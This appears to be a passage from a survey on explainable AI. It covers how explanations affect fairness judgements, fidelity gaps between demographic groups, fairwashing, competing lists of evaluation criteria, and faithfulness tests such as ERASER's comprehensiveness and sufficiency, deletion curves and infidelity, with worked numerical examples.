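Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by *demographic parity*, here the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men, so a value of 1 means equal rates. The model's value was 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 warning level in US anti-discrimination law. The analysis covered 350 lay people, some of whom saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

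The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was one of the features, but not when the model used universities. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who did not, so their decisions were less equal. This happened even though those who saw gender in the chart were more likely to call the model unfair.

Participants' comments suggest how the explanations misled them. People who saw no charts judged universities by their own impressions, while some who saw charts adopted the model's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant, who knew that the model was biased, wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

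The charts made decisions less equal but more accurate. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from agreeing with the biased model, because the researchers had created the link between gender and repayment themselves and included it in their estimates of who would repay.

Before the second round, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. They also told some people in the university groups which colleges had mostly female students. People without charts who received both pieces of information became more aware of the indirect bias, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. People with charts became more aware of it and accepted more women, while their accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

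This improvement is relative to decisions that the charts had already made less equal. People who had both charts and warnings did not decide significantly more equally than people who had neither, so the warnings seem mainly to have offset the harm done by the charts.

### Overriding the right decisions

People who notice bias may reject the AI's advice in the wrong cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), an AI helped participants guess a person's occupation from a short biography. Explanations changed how fair participants thought the AI was, and these perceptions were related to how often they followed its advice.

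In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words about gender than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Goyal and colleagues add that some of the experiment's overrides made the decisions less fair.

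The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though explanations made people accept a biased model's advice in one and reject it in the other. Goyal and colleagues compared giving people explanations with giving them none, while Schoeffer and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted different words. In both, people could see that the AI used gender and still did not correct the decisions that needed correcting.

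One reason may be that bias is a pattern across many cases, while the person decides one case at a time. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. A loan officer who sees that the model refused a woman cannot tell whether it would have approved her if she were a man. Reversing every refusal of a woman would be too crude, because it would also approve women whom the model would have refused if they were men.

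A sensitivity explanation would answer the officer's question directly by stating whether a different gender would have changed the outcome. Dodge and colleagues found this style promising, but they measured only fairness ratings, so their experiment does not show that it leads to better decisions. A sensitivity explanation would also miss a model's reliance on universities, since changing the applicant's gender but not the university would leave the prediction the same.

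### What people count as fair

People need a standard of fairness before an explanation can help them judge it, and two studies from 2026 show how much these standards vary. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible joint models: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

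When the separate models did equally well, or participants had no information about those models, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants often considered it fairer to keep the difference. Their answers depended on what they believed had caused it, such as a harder diagnosis or a lack of data. Tong and colleagues recruited many participants through a computer science department and data science groups, so the general public may judge differently.

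The study suggests how a false explanation could affect people's judgement of fairness, although it did not test explanations. If a hospital told patients that a disease was harder to detect in one group, when the real cause was poor data, some of them might accept a difference they would otherwise reject.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit model. Some criteria concerned outcomes, such as equal approval rates, while others concerned procedure. For example, participants could use the researchers' software to require that gender contribute nothing to the decision, or that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history.

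Approval rates alone can't show whether a model follows a procedural rule of this kind, because a model can produce equal rates while still using gender. Checking the rule requires an accurate account of what the model uses, and Luo and colleagues chose a model whose weights provide that directly. An assessor of a black-box model would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, and if that explanation were unfaithful, the model could wrongly pass or fail.

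### Explanations that are better for some groups

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes how unequal explanations could harm patients. In its example, a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. For male patients, the explanations reveal this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly name fever and heart rate as the basis for its predictions, so doctors trust the model and more women receive a wrong diagnosis.

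The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that the fairness of explanations should be its own field of study. It criticises earlier surveys for assuming that fair predictions, or explanations that are good on average, are enough.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose two measures of such differences. Both start from fidelity, for which they use several scores. The simplest is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. If F is this share for everyone and Fⱼ is the share for group j, the *maximum fidelity gap from average* is

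max over all groups j of (F − Fⱼ)

It shows how far the average overstates the quality of explanations for the worst-served group. The *mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups* is

[ 2 / (G(G − 1)) ] × Σ |Fₖ − Fⱼ|

where G is the number of groups and the sum runs over every pair of them. This is the average difference between two groups.

Suppose that a bank has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. A surrogate agrees with the bank's model for 855 people in group A (95%) and 70 people in group B (70%). It therefore agrees for 925 of the 1,000 applicants, or 92.5%. The maximum gap from average is 92.5 − 70 = 22.5 percentage points, and the mean gap between the groups is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The first row of this table shows these results, and the others change the sizes of the groups or swap their explanations:

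| Applicants in A and B | Fidelity for A | Fidelity for B | Overall fidelity | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 22.5 | 25 |
| 500 and 500 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 900 and 100 | 70% | 95% | 72.5% | 2.5 | 25 |

With two groups, the maximum gap from average equals the mean gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of applicants. In the last row, that share is 10%. The majority gets much worse explanations than the minority, but the maximum gap is only 2.5 points because the majority's explanations largely determine the average. An assessor who sees only this figure could conclude that the two groups receive similar explanations.

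### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues measured both gaps on four data sets, with two kinds of model and four explanation methods. These are the results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
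| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Re-offending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were much smaller when the model was a logistic regression, at most 2.4 points on either measure. LIME's weighted sum resembles a logistic regression more than it resembles a neural network. Surrogates that imitated the whole model also had gaps, and their maximum gap from average was as high as 13.5 points.

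In the income data, the group with better explanations made up about a third of the people (6.9 / 20.6) and was probably women. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied the same data and treated men as the disadvantaged group because women's incomes were easier to predict. Balagopalan and colleagues also observed that the group with the worst explanations was not always a minority.

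SHAP had no gaps in this experiment when it used all the features. But SHAP's numbers always add up to the model's output, so this does not prove that the individual numbers are equally accurate for all groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as designers often do to make them readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

Dai and colleagues used different measures, and SHAP did worse. They tested six methods on three data sets, comparing groups by the fidelity, stability, consistency and brevity of their explanations. SHAP showed a significant difference between groups in 29.6% of its tests, compared with 11.1% for LIME. For one measure, they made small random changes to the features outside an explanation's top five and recorded how much the model's output moved. An explanation can do badly on this measure even if its numbers add up perfectly.

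Across all methods, 30 of 162 tests (18.5%) found a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so most of these differences are probably real. Even a real difference may not be unfair, because a model may use more features for one group than for another, and a faithful explanation should then be longer for that group.

The practical effect of these gaps is uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who decides with the help of a model and its explanations. Larger gaps in fidelity led to larger differences in the accuracy of the officer's decisions for men and women. With 60,000 applicants a year, they estimate that unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions, or about one per 300 applicants. But the study involved no real admissions officers, and its assumptions about how explanations influence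 people came from an experiment on a different task.

### Why the gaps arise

A common suspicion is that the data contain too few people from the disadvantaged group. Mhasawade and colleagues tested this and other causes on simulated data, in which they could change one thing at a time, using LIME for the explanations. These were the largest mean gaps they found between the groups:

| Cause | Example | Largest gap, in percentage points |
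|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | Working longer hours raises income more for men than for women | 27.63 |
| Covariate shift | The training data leave out women who work short hours | 4.52 |
| Sample size | Only 5% of the training data come from women | 1.6 |
| Omitted variable | The model lacks a feature that affects income | 1.6 |

Concept shift was by far the most important cause of the gaps. A model that treats a feature differently for different people is probably harder to imitate with one simple weighted sum. The real income data also contained a concept shift, with gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points, so the simulation's largest figure is an extreme case.

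These results suggest that collecting more data from a minority may do little to improve its explanations. Similarly, when Balagopalan and colleagues gave every group equal weight in the data used to train surrogate decision trees, the gaps did not reliably shrink. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's surrogate had first got wrong did narrow the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

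Removing information about group membership can help or harm. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models for the intensive-care data on ten features that revealed little about a patient's sex, the gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. On the bar exam data, the same approach produced useless models that gave every student the same prediction. Mhasawade and colleagues found that gaps were larger when a model lacked a protected characteristic that affected how other features related to the outcome. Lenders may face this problem, since US law prohibits them from using gender in loan decisions.

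Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, go further and treat unequal explanations as a sign that the model itself is biased. They rank explanations by quality and select the best, for example the top 20%. One measure compares the share of each group that receives these explanations, and another compares their average quality between groups. They also propose a training method that reduces the differences.

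Unequal explanations are weak evidence of a biased model, however, because the explanation method may be at fault. One intensive-care model that Balagopalan and colleagues tested predicted death at rates that differed by only 1% between men and women. Yet its surrogate tree's score for reproducing the model's ranking of patients differed by 8.1 points between the sexes. The measures that Zhao and colleagues propose are also limited because they ignore how bad the explanations outside the top group are.

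A smaller gap is not always an improvement. If fidelity is 95% for one group and 70% for another, a designer could remove the gap by lowering both to 65%, which would make the explanations worse for both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. Explanations that are equally bad for everyone would also score poorly by this standard.

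### Explanations that hide discrimination

A surrogate can be equally faithful to all groups and still make a biased model look fair. Suppose a credit model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a difference of 20 percentage points. A surrogate imitates the model but wrongly shows eight of the approved men as refused and eight of the refused women as approved. It matches the model for 92 people in each group, yet it shows 52 men and 48 women getting loans, a difference of only 4 points.

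Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general rule about such cases:

difference shown by the surrogate − difference in the model = average error for men − average error for women

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. In the example, the average error is −0.08 for men and +0.08 for women. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives −0.16, which accounts for the fall in the gap between men and women from 20 points to 4.

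The surrogate agrees with the model for 92% of the men and 92% of the women. Its fidelity is high and both of the gaps defined earlier are zero, but it understates the difference in approval rates by four-fifths. Agreement rates don't show the direction of the errors, so anyone who judges a model's fairness from a surrogate should also compare the average signed errors between groups. For one of the surrogate trees on the bar exam data, this comparison gave an average difference of 4.9 points between racial groups.

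Such errors can be accidental, but an organisation may also want them. Dai and colleagues summarise research by Aïvodji and others on *fairwashing*, which means constructing explanations that make an unfair model's decisions look reasonable. They also describe work by Slack and others, who showed that someone can build an openly discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations. An auditor who distrusts the company's explanations and runs a standard method on the model may therefore be misled too.

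A truthful explanation can fail to reveal discrimination. If a model discriminates by gender, using an applicant's university as a proxy, an explanation that names the university is correct, but a reader who does not know which universities admit mostly women will not notice the discrimination.

For these reasons, an auditor should not accept an innocent-looking explanation as evidence that a model is fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness when the assessor can see only its inputs and outputs. The auditor can compare approval rates and errors between groups directly, using applicants the auditor chooses. This requires knowing each applicant's group and confirming that the bank actually uses the model being tested.

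The auditor can also change an applicant's race and run the model again, as Dodge and colleagues did. If the prediction changes, the model uses race directly, but even if it doesn't, the model may still use a proxy for race.

Explanations can help an auditor decide what to investigate. If postcodes often appear in them, the auditor can check how closely postcodes correlate with race in the bank's data. An explanation that suggests discrimination needs checking as much as one that doesn't, since a surrogate's explanation can include race even if the model it approximates never used it.

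Comparing outcomes shows whether groups fare differently, but not which features cause the difference. Tong and colleagues found that the cause may determine whether people consider the difference unfair. To identify the cause, an auditor needs either access to the model's internals or explanations that someone has tested against the model.

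## Which criteria the literature names and how much work each has received

Before testing an explanation, an assessor has to decide which properties a good one should have. Researchers have published many lists of such criteria. The lists overlap, but they often use different names for the same property, and a term sometimes means different things in different lists.

### Five lists

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) has the shortest list, with three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model predicts, for example on test data. Descriptive accuracy is how objectively an explanation method captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether an explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they are working on. The two kinds of accuracy can conflict, because a simple model is easy to describe accurately but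 may predict less well on complex data. Post-hoc methods leave the predictions unchanged but may describe the model less accurately. Murdoch and colleagues use relevancy to help decide which loss of accuracy matters more.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), by Sokol and Flach, separates usability requirements, such as interactivity and novelty, from requirements for developers. Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite it for eight of the twelve criteria in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). They asked people how important each criterion is for different tasks.

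Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties, called the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". Six are about an explanation's content, three about its presentation and three about its user. Dembinsky and colleagues compared earlier lists and reduced them to seven criteria for their VXAI framework, which covers only tests that a program can run without people. They dropped four of the Co-12 (composition, confidence, context and controllability), partly because a program cannot easily measure them.

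The table aligns the five lists. M stands for Murdoch and colleagues, S for *Explainability Fact Sheets*, N for Nauta and colleagues, L for Liao and colleagues and D for Dembinsky and colleagues.

| Names | Meaning | Reason offered | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy (M) | The model's outputs are right | A wrong model teaches nothing reliable about the world | Neither |
| Descriptive accuracy (M), correctness (N), faithfulness (L), part of fidelity (D) | What the explanation says is true of the model | A false explanation gives no insight into the model | Trust; also fairness, according to Albini and colleagues |
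| Completeness (S, N, L), part of fidelity (D) | It covers everything that drives the output | Missing reasons give a wrong picture of the decision | Trust |
| Consistency (N, D) | The same input always gets the same explanation | Explanations should not vary for reasons unrelated to the model | Trust |
| Continuity (N, D), stability (L) | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Erratic explanations are unreliable | Trust |
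| Confidence (N), uncertainty communication (L) | It shows how certain the output or the explanation is | People can then rely on the AI appropriately | Trust |
| Translucence (L), contextfulness (S) | It states its own limits | Limits affect how far people should trust the explanation | Trust |
| Coherence (S, N, L), plausibility (D) | It fits what people know and expect | People accept and interpret it more easily | Trust |
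| Contrastivity (N), part of plausibility (D) | It distinguishes this output from the alternatives | People ask why one thing happened and not another | Neither |
| Covariate complexity (N), part of parsimony (D) | It uses concepts that people understand | People favour simple, recognisable patterns | Neither |
| Compactness (N, L), parsimony (S, D) | It is short | People can take in only so much | Neither |
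| Composition (N) | Its format and structure are clear | Some formats are easier to read | Neither |
| Comprehensibility (L) | It is easy to understand | People can use it without losing time | Neither |
| Relevancy (M), context (N), personalisation (S, L) | It suits the reader's needs and expertise | Different readers need different things | Neither |
| Actionability (S, L), part of context (N) | It helps the reader decide what to do next | Its value depends on the reader's goal | Neither |
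| Novelty (S, L) | It tells the reader something new | Scientists may use explanations to make discoveries | Neither |
| Interactivity (S, L), controllability (N) | The reader can question or correct it | People have different gaps in their knowledge | Neither |
| Coverage (D) | The method gives an explanation in every case | The method is then more widely usable | Neither |
| Efficiency (D) | The method is fast and works on many models | The method is then more practical | Neither |

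The reasons given in the five lists often concern trust, but none concerns fairness. The only fairness argument in the table is Albini and colleagues' argument for descriptive accuracy. Nauta and colleagues place fairness outside the scope of their review. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude it because they regard it as a property of the model, not of the explanation. But explanations can be unfair too, so anyone who starts from one of these lists to assess an explanation has to add fairness checks.

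The trust argument for plausibility is also weaker than the others, because an explanation that is easier to accept can produce unwarranted trust.

### Words with more than one meaning

The term "fidelity" causes the most confusion. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. They include both correctness and completeness in it because the two are hard to test separately. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean the agreement between an explanation's outputs and the model's. They class it as a test of completeness and stress that it does not measure correctness, although some researchers present it as if it did.

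Nauta and colleagues describe correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", and divide completeness into two kinds. *Output-completeness* is how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output. *Reasoning-completeness* is how much of the model's internal process the explanation describes. A surrogate trained only to copy outputs can be almost fully output-complete without describing any of that process.

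"Consistency" usually means that repeating the explanation method on the same model and input gives the same result. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) restates an older list in which the word means that different models trained for the same task have similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that requirement. Two credit models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and identical explanations would then be false for at least one of them.

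Similar names can also mean different things. "Context" in the Co-12 concerns the reader's needs, while "contextfulness" in the fact sheets concerns the explanation's limits. Liao and colleagues call openness about those limits "translucence", but "translucency" in the older list means how far an explanation method looks inside the model. An assessor told that a method has high fidelity or consistency should therefore check which test produced the score.

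### How researchers evaluate new methods

Researchers do not always test for the criteria that the literature names. Of the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 33% offered only convincing examples as evidence, 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, recruited experts in the field where people would use the method.

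The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over those years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The papers all came from twelve leading conferences, so research published elsewhere may have been evaluated less thoroughly. About half of the papers at the more application-oriented conferences relied on examples alone, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones.

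Papers with quantitative results usually covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 covered exactly one, often coherence. Across all the papers, coherence and output-completeness were the most commonly measured. Coherence tests compare the explanation with what people expect, and output-completeness tests concern the model's outputs but not how it reached them, so neither kind of test shows that an explanation is true of the model.

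### Where the metrics are

Nauta and colleagues also collected the automated evaluation methods from these papers and 49 others that applied or evaluated existing explanation methods. They found at least one for every Co-12 property, but very few for five of them:

| Property | What the automated methods measure | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether models with the same outputs get the same explanation | 2 |
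| Composition | How realistic a generated image or text is | 3 |
| Confidence | Whether stated certainty matches actual accuracy | 2 |
| Context | How hard a suggested change is to make, or how well simulated users do with the explanation | 4 |
| Controllability | Whether explanations improve after users give feedback | 2 |

By comparison, about 60 papers measured coherence by comparing explanations with what experts or annotators would expect.

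The VXAI review is more recent and much larger. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, 12 target plausibility, six continuity, five parsimony, two coverage, two consistency, and one efficiency. These numbers add up to more than 41 because some groups target two criteria.

The count for fidelity needs care because Dembinsky and colleagues also count its largest group under plausibility. The 119 sources in this group compare explanations with a known right answer. If researchers create data in which only one feature can determine the output, they have good grounds for saying what a true explanation should show. But if the right answer comes from human annotators, the test mostly measures plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a bad model would get a low score.

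The review also shows that much less work has gone into comparing explanations with a model's internal workings, as descriptive accuracy requires, than with its outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 sources for metrics that compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model, but only three for metrics that compare how the two models reach their outputs. Even those metrics are indirect. One of them checks whether SHAP ranks the same features highest for both models, so the result depends on SHAP being right.

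The ratio of 34 to 3 exaggerates the gap, because both groups apply only to surrogates and other tests also involve a model's internals. In five sources, researchers scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes. In twelve, they apply an explanation method to a readable model whose reasoning they already know. Adding these to the three gives at most 20 sources, compared with up to 85 for tests that change the input and compare the model's response with a feature attribution. Even on this broader count, researchers have proposed far more ways to compare explanations with a model's behaviour than with its internals.

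### What a low count means

Some criteria have few metrics because they are easy to measure. Efficiency has only one group of metrics, execution time, but 34 sources contributed to it. Coverage is almost as simple, since a researcher only has to check whether the method returns an explanation. Consistency often needs no test, because a method with no random element gives the same result every time.

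Other criteria have few automated metrics because they depend on the reader. Five of the seven types of user study that Nauta and colleagues describe can measure context, so the four papers in the table are only part of the work on it. Dembinsky and colleagues left out tests with people, so their counts cannot show whether researchers neglect these criteria.

Nauta and colleagues say that none of the seven types of user study measures correctness. Pinto and Paquette (2024) disagree in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, arguing that forward simulation measures faithfulness very directly because people can predict a model's outputs only if the explanation reflects the model. But a surrogate that uses the wrong features can also lead people to the right predictions, so forward simulation is better evidence of output-completeness, which is how Nauta and colleagues classify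 it.

The VXAI counts also reflect how many metrics researchers have proposed, not how often they use them. Dembinsky and colleagues included a source only if it proposed a new metric or a variant of one, so a metric that hundreds of researchers use unchanged would count once. Dembinsky and colleagues add that one strong metric may capture a criterion better than several weak ones. A high count can even mean that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a criterion. Fidelity, for example, has 18 groups of metrics but still no generally accepted measure.

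These reasons do not fully explain the low count for agreement with a model's internals. This agreement is hard to measure, and a user study would not help because users cannot see the internals. Researchers may have neglected the problem or found it too difficult, and the counts do not show which. Testing the model's outputs is not a substitute. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and others that for any classifier, someone can construct another with the same outputs but arbitrarily different explanations.

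Comparing the counts with what people need is a better way to look for neglect. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The table shows six average ratings next to the number of VXAI groups for the nearest criterion:

| Criterion | Experts | End-users | VXAI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
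| Faithfulness | 4.30 | 4.38 | 18 |
| Translucence | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Uncertainty communication | 4.15 | 4.26 | 0 |
| Stability | 4.01 | 4.15 | 6 |
| Compactness | 3.45 | 2.98 | 5 |
| Coherence | 3.23 | 3.71 | 12 |

Translucence and uncertainty communication look neglected, because both groups rated them almost as highly as faithfulness and VXAI has no metrics for them. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty. By contrast, coherence has many metrics but fairly low ratings.

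However, the ratings are opinions about imagined situations. People may misjudge what would help them, as Buçinca's participants did when they preferred the designs that protected them least. So low ratings for compactness do not show that people would cope well with long explanations.

### Choosing criteria for a reader

No explanation is likely to do well on all the criteria, because some conflict. A complete explanation of a large model cannot be short, and a faithful explanation of a strange model cannot match what people expect. An explanation can also do well on several criteria and still be useless. If a bank told every refused applicant that their income was too low, its explanations would be short, consistent, continuous and plausible, but often false.

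The importance of each criterion depends on what the reader wants to do. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts' ratings varied with the task, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. They did not vary significantly with the field, such as medicine or lending. But each expert considered only one of five fields, so the survey could have missed real differences. An assessor can choose criteria in five steps:

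1. Write down who will read the explanation, what they already know and what they will do with it.
2. Consider what would happen if the explanation were false, incomplete or hard to understand, and set a minimum standard wherever the harm would be serious.
3. Rank the other criteria, and decide which to sacrifice when they conflict.
4. Choose several tests for each important criterion, include random explanations for comparison, and involve people where the criterion depends on the reader.
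5. If the explanations affect people in different groups, check that they meet the minimum standards for each group.

The minimum standards are needed because a combined score can hide a serious failure. Liao and colleagues suggest using their importance ratings as weights. An explanation's score would then be

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is its score on criterion i and wᵢ is the importance of that criterion for the task. For auditing, the average ratings were 4.66 for faithfulness, 4.36 for translucence, 4.28 for completeness and 3.60 for comprehensibility. Suppose that one explanation scores only 0.4 for faithfulness but 0.9 for the other three. Its weighted score is 0.76. An explanation that scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.65 for the others gets 0.72. The less faithful explanation wins, even though faithfulness has the largest weight. With a minimum of 0.8 for faithfulness, the auditor would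 reject it before calculating the weighted score.

Some combined scores don't measure whether an explanation is true. Islam and colleagues propose a formula that gives a higher score when there are fewer inputs, fewer items in the explanation and less interaction between them. An invented explanation with two items would score as well as an equally simple true one.

Pinto and Paquette also favour minimum standards. They argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it must be stable to be faithful and plausible to be intelligible. Neither dependence always holds. If a model treats two almost identical applicants very differently, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply between them. And a loan officer can easily understand that a model refused someone because of their application number, even though that reason is implausible. An assessor who required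 plausibility would discard the explanations that reveal a defective model.

A loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan, whether its records contain a mistake, and what would change the decision. Applicants usually cannot check the explanation themselves, so the minimum standard for correctness should be high. The explanation must include the main reason for the refusal, and every reason it gives must have contributed to the refusal.

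Actionability and clarity come next. Nauta and colleagues describe tests that score each change a counterfactual suggests by how hard it is to make. Raising an income by 5,000, for example, is scored as easier than raising it by 50,000. But if a bank mentions only things a loan applicant can change, it may hide the real reason for its decision. It should use actionability only to choose among true explanations.

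How complete an explanation needs to be depends on the applicant's plans. Islam and colleagues observe that people prefer short, selective explanations, but that legal purposes require a complete account of every influence. Two or three main reasons may be enough for someone who wants to apply again, but not for someone who suspects discrimination. Coherence should count for little, since a surprising reason may be the first sign of an error in the bank's records.

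A clinician decides about one patient at a time, often quickly, and usually knows more about the disease than about the model. For decision support, survey participants rated uncertainty communication highest (4.31), followed by translucence (4.24) and faithfulness (4.22). Completeness scored much lower (3.34), since the clinician needs to understand one prediction, not the whole system. Experts also rated interactivity highly (4.29), but end-users gave it only 3.81.

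The standard for correctness can be lower if the clinician uses the explanation only to find test results worth checking, but not if the clinician gives it to the patient as the reason for a risk score.

The most direct test would use past cases to measure how appropriately clinicians rely on the AI. Liao and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation when a prediction is uncertain, which forward simulation does not measure.

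**An auditor** has more time and expertise, and may have access to the model's internals. A false explanation could lead the auditor to approve a discriminatory model, so correctness needs the highest standard here. The survey supports this, with faithfulness rated 4.66 for auditing. Translucence and completeness came next, while compactness was near the bottom (2.84), so the auditor can accept a long, technical explanation.

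Dembinsky and colleagues include resistance to deliberate manipulation in continuity, so continuity also matters if the company has a reason to hide something. They also distinguish tests of an explanation method in general from tests of explanations in the system where people use them. Retraining the model or using specially designed data can show that a method often works, but not that it works on this bank's model. The auditor needs to test explanations of the bank's actual decisions, separately for each group of applicants.

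## Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour

An auditor who doubts that low income caused a refusal can change the income, run the model again and see whether the risk score changes. Most tests of faithfulness are more elaborate versions of this experiment. The tester needs permission to run the model on inputs they choose, but doesn't need access to its internals.

### Removing the reasons or keeping only them

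DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that read text, define two simple tests for explanations that select some words as the reason for a prediction. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on the full text x, and r is the selected words, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because the model's confidence should fall when the reasons are removed. When only the reasons are kept, its confidence should stay almost the same, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite the name.

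Suppose that a text consists of three words, and the model gives these scores:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C (A removed) | 0.8 |
| A and C (B removed) | 0.6 |
| A alone | 0.6 |
| B alone | 0.2 |

One explanation names A as the reason and another names B:

| Reason named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
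| A | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The two tests disagree, though both are working correctly. A is the better reason by sufficiency because A alone brings the model close to its answer. But B and C together can almost replace A, whereas A and C cannot make up for the loss of B. B is therefore the better reason by comprehensiveness, even though it has little effect alone.

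Many explanations give every word a weight instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues test the words with the highest weights and average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's score by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 when the weights were random. Keeping only LIME's top words lowered the score by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random weights. LIME also did well on most of the other data sets, but it may have an advantage because both it and the test work by removing words.

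### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers often use a *deletion curve*. They replace pixels, for example with black, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record the model's score as they go. If the explanation has found the pixels that matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For an *insertion curve*, they start with a blank or blurred image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a quick rise in the score and a large area under the curve are good.

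A simpler test compares only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one. An explanation could pass this test even if all the features in between were in the wrong order.

### Predicting the size of a change

Rankings ignore the actual numbers in a feature attribution. *Infidelity*, which comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, checks whether those numbers predict how far the output will move:

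infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a change to the input, φ·I is the change in output that the attribution φ predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. A lower score is better because it means the predicted changes are closer to the actual ones.

In the three-word example, let 1 mean a word is present and 0 mean it is missing, and suppose the tester removes either A or B. An attribution that gives A 0.3 and B 0.1 predicts drops of 0.3 and 0.1. The actual drops are 0.1 and 0.3, so the infidelity is 0.04. Swapping the two attribution scores reduces it to zero.

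The result changes if the tester keeps one word and removes the other two. Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.3, so the weights of B and C must add up to 0.3. Keeping only B lowers it by 0.7, so the weights of A and C must add up to 0.7. A's weight must therefore be 0.4 higher than B's, so the best attribution ranks A above B. When the tester removes single words instead, the best attribution ranks B above A, even though the model and the formula are the same.

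Yeh and colleagues prove that the tester's choice of changes to the input determines which explanation scores best, so a tester can decide in advance which method will win. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best possible explanation is the gradient, the derivative used in the simplest saliency maps. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which records how far the output drops. If the tester removes groups of features with a particular set of probabilities, the best is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. The last two results hold after multiplying the explanation by the input.

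### A surrogate's agreement with the model

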